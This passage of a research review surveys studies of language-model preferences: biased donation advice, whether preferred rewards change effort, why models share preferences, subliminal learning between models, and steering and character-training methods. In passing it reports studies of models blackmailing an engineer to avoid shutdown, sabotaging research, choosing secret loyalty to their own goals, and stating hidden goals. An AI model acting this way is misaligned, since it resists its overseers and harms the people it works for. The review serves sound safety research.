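The models' reasons for refusing also changed with the recipients. Three of the models called the donation a personal decision in 96% to 99% of refusals involving the most preferred recipients, but in 51% to 61% of those involving the least preferred, where they appealed to neutrality more often. A user who received one of these refusals could not tell that the model might have answered for different recipients.

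### Accuracy and effort

Slama and colleagues then tested whether the models' preferences affected their performance. In this test, the user was in a competition, needed the answer to a yes-or-no question about a short passage, and promised to give the prize to a named recipient. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient. A third tended to be less accurate, but the effect was statistically significant on only one of the two question sets. The other two showed no relationship between preference and accuracy.

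Where preference affected accuracy, the effect was small. Model C answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred. Refusals also varied by model. Model C refused more often when it disliked the recipient, model D refused more often when it preferred the recipient, model E showed no significant pattern, and the other two never refused.

The last tests used agentic tasks, in which a model works through several steps with tools such as a web search. Slama and colleagues gave the models 53 general-assistant tasks and 16 cybersecurity challenges, and named either a well-liked or a disliked recipient. No model's success rate differed significantly between the two groups of recipients. But the tests were too small to detect a gap of less than one percentage point, like the one on the reading questions. Each model attempted the general tasks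 1,325 times for each group, so if about half of the attempts succeeded, chance alone could easily produce a gap of two or three points.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested more directly whether a preferred reward makes a model try harder. They used forced choices to find how seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, ranked outcomes. The outcomes were policies and lives saved, which varied by nationality, religion and species. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the held-out choices on average, so the preferences were as coherent as in earlier studies.

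Zhou and Ackerman then told each model that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The entries were essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. For each pair of entries, one outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other models judged the entries without seeing the outcomes.

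The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

The tasks were sensitive enough to detect extra effort. When Zhou and Ackerman told the models to do their best work, the entries won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2%. The models also had room to improve on the ordinary prompt, since the effort instruction easily beat it, but preferred outcomes did no better than that prompt. Preferred outcomes could still have a small effect, or a larger one in the most advanced models, which Zhou and Ackerman did not test because of the cost.

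Consequences stated in the prompt could still affect the work. When winning would fund something harmful, the models' entries beat entries written with no stated outcome only 40.5% of the time, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. They chose these harmful outcomes because post-training had probably taught models to avoid them, rather than by using each model's own ranking. An aversion that developers train into a model may therefore carry over to its work when a preference measured by forced choice does not.

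Zhou and Ackerman suggest that preferences that seem misaligned may not be a safety concern if they do not motivate the model. But the donation results show that a preference can affect users without changing the model's effort. A model that values people of some nationalities above others could write equally good essays for both groups and still give biased advice about whom to help.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) reached a more positive conclusion about effort. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The ratings predicted which of two tasks a model would choose and carry out in a separate session. The ratings also correlated with the judged quality of the work, at 0.33 for those given before the task and 0.41 for those given afterwards.

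These correlations compare different tasks, so they may partly reflect how well a model can do each one. For example, counting from one to a billion is in a low-rated group of tasks, and no model could finish it in a single reply. When Nahum and colleagues kept the task the same and changed only the encouragement, including a promise of $1,000, the effects on quality were mixed. Telling the models that the task was meaningless or their effort futile did reduce quality. This fits Zhou and Ackerman's finding that models respond more reliably to what a prompt says about effort than to a reward.

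### Which behaviour a preference predicts

This table shows the number of models in which a measured preference, or a motivation rating in the study by Nahum and colleagues, predicted each kind of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Study | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a task and carrying it out | Nahum and colleagues | 5 of 5 |
| Advice on donations | Slama and colleagues | 5 of 5 |
| Refusing to advise on donations | Slama and colleagues | 5 of 5 |
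| Accuracy on reading questions | Slama and colleagues | 2 of 5, with the reverse in one |
| Refusing to answer reading questions | Slama and colleagues | 1 of 5, with the reverse in one |
| Success on agentic tasks | Slama and colleagues | 0 of 5, though the test could miss small effects |
| Quality of writing | Zhou and Ackerman | 0 of 7 |

Preferences predicted behaviour in every model when the request was about the things the model had compared or rated. When a preferred outcome was only a reward for good work, preferences predicted behaviour in some models or in none. The use of different models in separate studies cannot fully explain this contrast, because Slama and colleagues found both patterns in the same five models.

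Slama and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Helpfulness training may lead a model to do good work whoever benefits, in which case preferences could have more influence in a model where this training is weaker. Or the preferences may be shallow associations from the training text, strong enough to decide a comparison but too weak to affect a longer task. Testing the same preferences in models with different amounts of helpfulness training would help decide between these explanations.

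## Why would separately trained models share preferences?

Separately trained models may share preferences because they learn from much of the same text, including text about AI, and because developers train them towards similar goals. Some also learn from other models' answers. Experiments show that each of these can change what a model favours, but not how much each contributes to the agreement between commercial models.

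### Similar answers to open questions

Models also respond similarly to requests that have no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. They measured similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

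Any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, which makes them more similar. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't fully explain the similarity.

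When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Neither study collected people's answers to the same requests, so we can't tell whether the models are unusually uniform or are repeating a common metaphor. Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear, but suggest shared data or training on text written by other models.

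### Overlapping pretraining text

Different developers collect much of their pretraining text from the same public web. If most writers treat saving a life as more important than owning a kayak, a model that predicts their writing well will probably learn that ordering. If this explanation is right, base models should already share many preferences, and they should agree most where human writers agree.

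*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found early support for this. The researchers had 32 models choose the better of two answers to real users' questions, then estimated how much each model valued 29 properties, such as clarity and friendliness. Models of similar size had similar preferences regardless of how developers had trained them, and post-training barely changed a base model's preferences. But the study measured judgements of answer quality, and its models are now old.

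Pretraining can also make models differ. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines reward models, which developers use in post-training to score a model's answers. Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model on people's choices between answers.

Researchers had ten reward models score every word in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma showed the same difference.

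Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data with identical settings. With about 77,000 human choices, the gap between them narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. With another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 choices to close most of the gap. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that much training. Shared preference data therefore made the models more alike but didn't eliminate the base model's influence.

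### Similar post-training

Most developers want an assistant that is helpful and avoids serious harm, and they use similar methods to produce one. If these shared goals and methods cause the agreement, models should become more alike during post-training, especially in the behaviour it targets. The reward models did become more alike during training, as the Gemma model's scores rose for words such as "choice" and the Llama model's rose for words such as "families". Similar targets could also explain why models from nine developers all put "sycophantic" near the bottom when ranking character traits.

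*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares models with people in psychology experiments. Post-training made models behave less like people in every area, and the effect was larger in newer generations. This suggests a common pressure on the models, but two models can both move away from human behaviour and still behave very differently from each other.

Post-training might also produce shared preferences that no developer intended. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a base model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, each training example makes the Assistant more like a character who would give the answer in that example.

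This would explain why training a model to write insecure code can make it express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. Someone who secretly inserts security flaws is more likely to be malicious. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the broader effect disappears, because the model is only following instructions.

If two base models learned similar characters from similar text, training each to be polite and helpful could select much the same Assistant. That Assistant could also have tastes that neither developer trained. Marks and colleagues give an example of a trait that probably came from pretraining. When they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that its goal was to make paperclips. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and Anthropic had no apparent reason to reward an interest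 in them. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their account explains the behaviour of AI assistants.

### Text about AI systems

The paperclip example shows how a model might learn from descriptions of AI what an AI is expected to want. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models, changing only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the training text. One model's documents described AI systems behaving badly, and the other's described them behaving well.

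The models then chose between two actions in scenarios about AI safety. In one, the model could make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The added documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions below, but not like those in the second.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
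|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same post-training. On the first set of questions, with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary web text made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one whose training included text about well-behaved AI. But the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The effect of such text on a base model therefore does not reliably predict its effect after post-training.

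These models were small, and each condition had one training run. Their post-training also omitted reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Commercial developers use reinforcement learning heavily, and it might weaken the influence of pretraining.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect at Anthropic. The researchers trained a model on stories about admirable AI systems and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. In a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Improvements from this kind of training lasted through reinforcement learning.

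Kutasov and colleagues think the model fell back on expectations from pretraining because its safety training had not covered situations like this. If so, models from different developers should behave most alike where post-training gives them little guidance. Their preferences about things like shutdown should also shift together as new models learn from more recent writing about AI.

### Training on other models' outputs

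A model trained on another's answers can copy preferences that are plain in the text. It can also pick up a preference from data that seem to have nothing to do with it, which researchers call subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls.
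2. The teacher continues lists of random-looking numbers.
3. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They train a "student" on the remaining replies, without the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often says "owl" if it started from the same base model as the teacher. A simplified calculation shows why the shared starting point helps. Suppose that the teacher is a copy of the student whose weights differ by a small amount Δ, and that this change makes it favour owls. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's predictions of numbers change when its weights change. The teacher's predictions then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the size of the step. The dot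 product of this step with Δ shows whether it points towards the teacher:

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

The right-hand side is never negative, so the step does not move the student away from the teacher. If the right-hand side is positive, the student moves partly in the direction that made the teacher favour owls, even though it is trained only on numbers. In a model with different weights, the same change Δ might have nothing to do with owls, so the argument no longer applies. The argument also covers the experiment above only if telling the teacher that it loves owls acts like a small change to its weights.

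Several follow-ups from 2026 found little or no transfer between different base models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, number lists did not transmit a preference for cats, dogs or tigers between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. *Beyond Owls* reports that a Qwen model became much better at counting letters after training on unrelated answers from a copy that had learned to count them, but a Nemotron student scored only 9.5% on the same task, against 9.3% for a control.

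Feng and colleagues found weak transfer with much more data. They trained student models on a million number lists from a Qwen model that had been told to love cats. A Qwen student then named cats as its favourite in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the training settings. A Llama student did so in only a few per cent of answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested which parts of a shared base model matter by comparing small Pythia models that differed in their initial weights, the order of their pretraining text, or both. This table shows how often a student favoured the target animal more than every control student did and, in those runs, the median rise in its probability of naming that animal.

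| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same initial weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and text order | 19% | 0.8 |

A preference can therefore pass between models without a shared base model, but in this experiment sharing one made the effect far stronger. That advantage largely disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. With this method, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Developers need access to those probabilities to use the method, which is easiest with their own models or open-weight ones.

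The strength of the effect also depends on how researchers train the student. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that the effect arises only with LoRA, a training method that limits how a model's weights can change. In their tests, it disappeared under full training, which can change all the weights freely. Feng and colleagues also found almost no transfer under full training with about 26,000 examples, but they did find it with much larger datasets. Tang and colleagues observed the effect under full training too, so LoRA strengthens it but is not essential.

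Ordinary prose can carry a preference between model families more easily than numbers can. In an experiment called phantom transfer, the teacher answers everyday requests and researchers remove answers that refer to its preference, but some traces remain. When the teacher favoured Catholicism, Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one answer in 200. Stricter filtering roughly halved the effect on students in one test.

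Number lists are therefore unlikely to explain much of the agreement between models such as GPT and Claude. If either learned preferences from the other's outputs, it more plausibly learned them from the meaning of the text. Hidden signals could matter more between versions in one family, but only if the new version keeps the old base model. If training on another model's outputs is an important cause of shared preferences, a student should share its teacher's unusual preferences as well as those common to most models.

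### Inertia between generations

*Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes four kinds of inertia that could carry behaviour from current models to future ones. One kind, direct inertia, works through training data, without anyone deciding to preserve the behaviour. A new model may learn from an earlier model's answers and reasoning, or from what people write online about "Claude" or "ChatGPT".

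Institutional inertia comes from inside the company, where changing a model's specification means getting agreement from many teams and perhaps rebuilding the training process. After billions of interactions, the company also knows the current behaviour's faults better than it would know a replacement's. The people who wrote the specification may be attached to it.

User-and-developer inertia comes from customers. OpenAI found it hard to withdraw GPT-4o because users liked its manner, and companies build software that assumes a model will refuse certain requests. Norm-setting inertia comes from public expectations. If people know that AI models are politically impartial, a company that makes one partisan will face objections. Both pressures could also make different developers' models more alike, since customers may expect a new supplier's model to behave like their old one.

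Forethought concedes that narrow, easily noticed behaviours are probably not hard to change, because a developer can create training data against them. Abstract or global attitudes could be much harder to change quickly. Similarly, Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the blackmail test brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but it still misbehaved in very different situations more often than later models did.

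The essay offers an argument but does not measure how strong each kind of inertia is. Claude's interest in introspection has changed, which suggests that some preferences have little inertia. Its aversion to harmful tasks has been steadier, but this may come from repeated training rather than inertia.

### Why models diverge

Forethought describes OpenAI's specification as more rules-based and Anthropic's as more character-based. When no instruction clearly applies, a model trained on rules might extend the closest rule to cover the case, while one trained on a character might do what that character would do. This could explain some of the differences in how Claude and OpenAI models respond when values conflict, but no experiment covered here isolates the effect of the specification.

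Character training can also give models different preferences. Anthropic's documents describe Claude in particular, and their effect seems to depend partly on the name. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would sabotage cancer research and found that it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. So general writing about AI could make models more alike, while each company's documents about its own model make them more different.

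A developer's product aims affect which situations it trains its models for. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all its training against harmful behaviour used ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail largely to this lack of training with tools. Adding tool descriptions to those chats substantially reduced the misbehaviour, even though the model had no use for the tools. Two companies with the same specification could therefore produce models that behave alike in conversation but differently when they work with tools.

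### Comparisons that would separate the causes

Comparing finished commercial models cannot separate these explanations, because the models differ in pretraining, post-training and use of other models' outputs at once. A better test would change one of these factors and keep the others fixed.

| What to vary | What to keep fixed | Cause it would test | Partial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training recipe | Base model | Post-training | Llama and Hermes |
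| Base model | Post-training recipe | Pretraining | Christian and colleagues' reward models |
| Pretraining text about AI | Other text and post-training | Text about AI | Tice and colleagues |
| Use of other models' outputs | Base model and the rest of the training | Training on outputs | Subliminal learning experiments |

Combining the first two comparisons would be more informative. Applying the same three post-training recipes to each of three base models would give nine finished models and 36 pairs. Nine pairs would share only a base model, nine would share only a recipe, and 18 would share neither. Higher agreement among pairs with the same base model would point to pretraining as the source of shared preferences, and higher agreement among pairs with the same recipe would point to post-training.

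The 18 pairs that share neither a base model nor a recipe are the most like models from different developers. If these pairs agreed strongly, the cause would have to be something common to all the base models or all the recipes. Researchers could then remove likely causes one at a time, such as text about AI or text written by other models. They would need to use several tests to rule out a shared reaction to one of them.

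Cost is the main obstacle to the pretraining comparisons. Training each of Tice and colleagues' four small models took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a specialised AI chip. Post-training one open-weight base model in several ways would be much cheaper and show how far preferences can differ when pretraining is identical.

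## Do methods of shaping preferences work on more than one model?

Training that changes a preference in one open-weight model usually changes it in others too, though often by a different amount. Prompts are less dependable, since wording that greatly changes one model's choices can have no effect on another's. Direct changes to a model's internal activity must be calculated separately for each model, and even then they work in only some of them.

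### Recipe, materials and product

A shaping method can "work on other models" in three senses. The recipe transfers if the same kind of training or intervention succeeds when researchers repeat it on another model. The materials transfer if researchers can also reuse the same prompt, dataset or written description. The product is what the method computes for one model, such as a set of changed weights, and it transfers only if researchers can put it into another model and get the same effect.

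Researchers can push a model's behaviour in some direction by adding a steering vector to its activations, the long list of numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. The vector must be the same length as that list. Gemma-3-27B has 5,376 activations per token at each layer, so its steering vectors don't fit a model with a different number.

Matching sizes would not solve the problem. Two networks that start training from different random weights have no reason to use the same activations for the same purpose. Suppose that wherever model 1 has activations h, model 2 has Rh, where R is a rotation, and that model 2's later layers reverse the rotation. The two models then give identical answers to every prompt. If adding v to model 1 makes it more cautious, model 2 needs Rv instead:

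R(h + v) = Rh + Rv

For a random rotation R in 5,376 dimensions, the cosine similarity between v and Rv is typically within about 0.014 (1/√5376) of zero. Adding v to model 2 would therefore hardly move it in the intended direction, Rv. So two models with exactly the same preferences could still need different vectors. Weight changes made for one model also transfer poorly to another, though this is less of a problem between fine-tuned copies of the same model.

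### The same prompt in ten models

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the US Federal Reserve and Stanford, tested ten open-weight models from five developers in the dictator game. In this game, one player offers another a share of a pot of money and keeps the rest. If the other player rejects the offer, the first keeps the whole pot, so someone who cared only about money would offer nothing.

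Most models tended to offer about half, but Gemma 3 offered nothing and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little. An offer near half is not always evidence of generosity. Phi 4 justified offering 40% partly on the grounds that people commonly accept such offers. Acceptance matters in the better-known ultimatum game, where a rejection leaves both players with nothing, but not in this game.

Cook and colleagues also varied the model's role, having it advise the first player in one version and play as the first player in another. This table shows the average share of the pot that their regression implies for seven of the models.

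| Model | Offer when advising | Offer when playing |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.8% | 43.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 5.7% | 51.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.1% | 44.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 | 53.3% | 54.0% |
| Phi 4 | 52.3% | 44.9% |

The same change of wording raised offers by more than 40 percentage points in three models, lowered them in Phi 4, and made little or no difference in the others. Scout responded but Maverick did not, although both belong to the same family and generation.

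Prompt masking, a more drastic rewording, kept the payoffs but disguised the game. In one version, a currency trader chose what discount to offer an institutional buyer. Offers generally moved towards zero as the situation became more anonymous and abstract, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing in the currency versions. The models' reasoning suggests that the disguise worked partly by making them rely less on what they knew about the original game. It may also have made a different preference relevant, since a model can favour sharing a windfall with a person but see no reason to give a bank a discount.

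Personas had less effect on most models. Cook and colleagues gave seven models descriptions of 60 fictional people, such as a secretary in Dallas, and told them to answer as those people. The choice of persona explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but only 1% to 6% in the other six models. Those six usually still preferred an even split and justified it in the persona's voice. A researcher who had tested only Gemma 3 would have concluded that personas were a powerful method.

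### Control vectors in two tasks

For more precise control, Cook and colleagues used control vectors (also called steering vectors). They wrote pairs of prompts that differed by only a few words. For example, one prompt told the model to be "rationally optimizing" and the other told it to be "fair and equitable". The difference between the model's activations for the two prompts gives a direction from fairness to self-interest. Adding a multiple of this direction should make the model more selfish, and subtracting it should make the model fairer.

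The researchers built the vectors from the currency version of the game and tested them on the ordinary one. They show results for Phi 4, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. In all four, one direction moved offers towards zero and the other towards half, although Gemma 3 needed an extreme setting before it shared. In this task, both the method for building the vectors and the prompt pairs worked in four model families.

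The vectors carried over less well to a job search. Each day, the model received unemployment benefit and a job offer, which it could accept permanently or reject. A patient worker should hold out for a higher wage, so the lowest wage a model accepts gives an estimate of its patience. A vector for risk tolerance moved Phi 4's estimated patience across a wide range but had no effect on Gemma 3's at any strength.

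Gemma 3 was among the most consistent models in this task and nearly always had a clear minimum wage, so erratic choices do not explain its resistance. Personas had influenced it in a different task, but here the choice of persona explained only about 1% of the variation. A method that works on a model in one task can therefore fail on the same model in another. Cook and colleagues suggest that some preferences may be spread too widely through the network for a control vector to capture.

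### Training a model towards chosen values

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on selected examples, so the change lasts without a special prompt. Mazeika and colleagues used it to move a model's utilities towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly. Political bias fell, and the effect extended to scenarios outside the training data. The experiment used only Llama 3.1 8B, though researchers could reuse the assembly's choices to train other models.

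Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, did repeat their method on several models. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B each of 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and one that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. The method has three steps:

1. The researchers write a constitution, which here means about ten first-person statements describing the character.
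2. A teacher model, GLM-4.5 Air, answers prompts in character, and the student model answers the same prompts normally. The student then learns to favour the teacher's answers through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one.
3. The student writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself, then trains on these texts.

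The constitutions are materials that the researchers reused for all three models. The reflections and the changed weights had to be new each time.

Maiya and colleagues measured how three models ranked about 150 character traits, using much the same test that Krishna and colleagues later used to compare developers. The average correlation between the models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. Three quite different models had come to favour similar traits, which is good evidence that the training method and the constitution transfer across models.

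The figure may overstate how far the models' characters converged. All three models learned from GLM-4.5 Air, which also judged which traits their answers showed, so some of the agreement could come from a shared GLM style. Another test used a separate classifier to identify the character from a model's writing. The trained model continued a conversation that began with an ordinary assistant's answer, which might make it drop the character. On a scale where 1 is perfect identification, the scores were 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. The third training step improved the score for every model, since the scores without it were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84.

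Activation steering was less consistent across models. When users told the models to stop role-playing, steered versions of Llama and Gemma mostly stayed in character, but Qwen often did not. The side effects of training also varied. Training on the same constitution for a malicious character lowered Llama's score on the MMLU exam from 67.4% to 53.9%, but Qwen's only from 74.1% to 73.5%. The constitution asks for misleading answers, so Llama may have lost little real knowledge.

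### Teaching models to avoid risk

Some researchers want to make AI systems risk-averse as a safeguard. A risk-averse system, even if misaligned, might prefer a modest, reliable payment for cooperating with people to a small chance of seizing far more. The training would have to use small stakes, because they are cheap to pay out, and still affect the system's choices when the stakes were enormous.

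The usual target is constant absolute risk aversion, in which an amount x has this utility:

u(x) = −e^(−αx)

The parameter α sets the strength of the aversion. To find the guaranteed amount that is as good as an uncertain payoff X, one averages e^(−αX) over the possible results and converts back to dollars:

Certainty equivalent = −(1/α) × ln(average of e^(−αX))

For a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing, with α at 0.01 per dollar, the average of e^(−αx) over the two payoffs x is 0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5, or 0.684. The certainty equivalent is about $38. A model that had learned this preference would take a certain $39 over the flip, but would choose the flip over a certain $37. The aim is a particular degree of caution, so a model that always chose the certain amount would fail.

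*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* compares three ways of training Qwen3-8B on small gambles. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) later reran all three in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, which describes the training sets in the table. The table's last column shows how often Qwen3-8B chose the safe option at astronomically high stakes.

| Training | What the model learns from | Safe choices |
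|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.45% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1,000 worked answers that apply the target utility | About 65% |
| Tie training | The same, but in 300 of the questions two or three options tie for best | About 67% |
| DPO | 600 pairs that favour the target answer over the one with the highest expected payoff | About 46% |

Ties may help by showing the model exactly which options the target preference ranks equally, but a gain of two percentage points is too small to establish that. The effects also appeared in Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. The results of activation steering again varied by model, and were better on Llama than on Qwen or Gemma.

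Dhoot and colleagues compared these methods with a form of character training on newer versions (Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-12B and Gemma-4-31B). They wrote 12 versions of a constitution for a risk-averse agent. For each model, a frozen copy with the constitution in its prompt acted as the teacher. The student wrote answers to open-ended problems without seeing the constitution and learned to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to each word. Since the teacher was a copy of the same model, the student could not simply be picking up another model's style.

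With the constitution in the prompt, all four models became risk averse to a similar degree. When tested without the prompt after training, both Gemma models nearly matched their teachers, but the Qwen models improved much less. A model's response to the prompt was therefore a poor predictor of how well training would instil the same preference.

The comparison also depended on the amount of training. The Qwen models improved early and then levelled off, while the Gemma models didn't improve until after about two million tokens, then improved sharply. A trial that stopped at two million tokens would have made Qwen look easier to train.

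When the researchers changed the format of the questions, for example by replacing numerical odds with words such as "likely", the best method depended on the model family. The best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the three older methods. On Gemma, the older methods did as well as character training or better. The Qwen figures make character training look somewhat better than it is, because they come from the best of 12 constitutions for each model.

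In all four models, statements about identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better than procedures for particular situations. Adding worked examples to the constitution usually made it less effective.

A test on many models may still cover only a few model families. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) applied supervised fine-tuning to six models, again with a fixed attitude to risk as the target. All six, including one with DeepSeek in its name, come from the Llama 3.1 or Qwen 2.5 families.

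### Finding a preference inside the model

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences in the activations of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They estimated each model's utilities from forced choices between tasks, then fitted a probe, a weighted sum of activations that predicts how much the model favours a task. The probe's weights form a preference vector, which researchers can also use to steer the model.

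| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and measured utilities for new tasks | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| The same, for topics left out of the probe's training | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a preference added in one sentence of a biography | 36 of 40 cases | 26 of 28 cases |
| Largest overall change in choices from steering, in percentage points | About 98 | About 17 |

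The first three results held in both models. In the biography test, the researchers changed one sentence in a ten-sentence description of the character the model was to play, for example from being fascinated by talks on AI to finding them dull. The 50 tasks stayed the same, but the probe's score usually changed most for the task that matched the changed sentence. This makes it unlikely that the probe was only recognising popular topics.

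Steering worked only on Gemma. Gilg and colleagues added the steering vector to the words describing one task and subtracted it from the words describing the other. As they varied the steering from one extreme to the other, Gemma's rate of choosing the first task went from about 1% to 99%. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

The researchers also steered Qwen, trying six layers and much greater strengths than in Gemma, but found no similar effect. Choices changed by at most 6 percentage points at a strength close to Gemma's, and by at most 17 at up to 40 times that strength. They used only ten pairs of tasks, versus 150 for Gemma, so they could have missed a small effect but probably not one as large as Gemma's. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, and this may weaken steering at a single layer. It is also more than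 four times as large as Gemma, so the researchers cannot separate the effects of size and design by comparing these two models.

The probe predicted preferences slightly better in Qwen than in Gemma, so accurate prediction doesn't guarantee control. Even in Gemma, the vector seems to be only one of several ways the model arrives at a choice. Removing that direction from Gemma's activations left about 98% to 99% of its choices unchanged.

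A probe can remain partly useful on fine-tuned copies of the model it was made for, but fine-tuning can also make it useless. A probe from the ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B predicted the preferences of 11 character-trained copies, released by Maiya and colleagues, better than assuming that each copy had kept the original preferences. But when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to be sadistic, the original probe's predictions had a correlation of −0.10 with the copy's preferences, compared with 0.71 for a new probe.

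### Learning the wrong lesson

A method can succeed on every model and still teach something other than what the researchers intended. Ashkinaze and colleagues built the Deep Value Benchmark (2025) to test for this. They show a model the choices of a user who, for example, always prefers formal answers that avoid harm to informal answers that promote justice. They then swap the styles, so the model has to choose between a formal answer that promotes justice and an informal one that avoids harm.

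Nine models followed the underlying value only 30% of the time on average, and all did worse than the 50% expected from random choices. They mostly followed the style. Repeating an experiment on more models would not expose this mistake, because all the models tend to make it. The test has to separate the value from the features that appear with it in the examples.

In the risk experiments, too, models trained on worked answers or answer pairs learned how to answer one kind of question better than they learned to be cautious. When Dhoot and colleagues removed the menu of options and asked them to divide a budget freely, these models often repeated their training template and put the whole budget on the gamble.

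Training can also shift preferences that nobody was trying to change. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng found in *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024) that training models to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more averse to financial risk. In Dhoot and colleagues' experiment, risk training also made all four models more inclined to favour immediate rewards over later ones. Their expressed desire to survive rose in some models and fell in others, so a developer could not predict that change from a test on a different model.

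Steering had a more dangerous side effect in Gemma, whose compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 65% when Gilg and colleagues applied the preference vector to all of its tokens.

### How widely researchers have tested each method

The main tests of every method in this table used only open-weight models. None of the experiments shows whether these methods would change a preference in Claude, GPT or Gemini.

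| Method | Source | Models | Families | Did the effect recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
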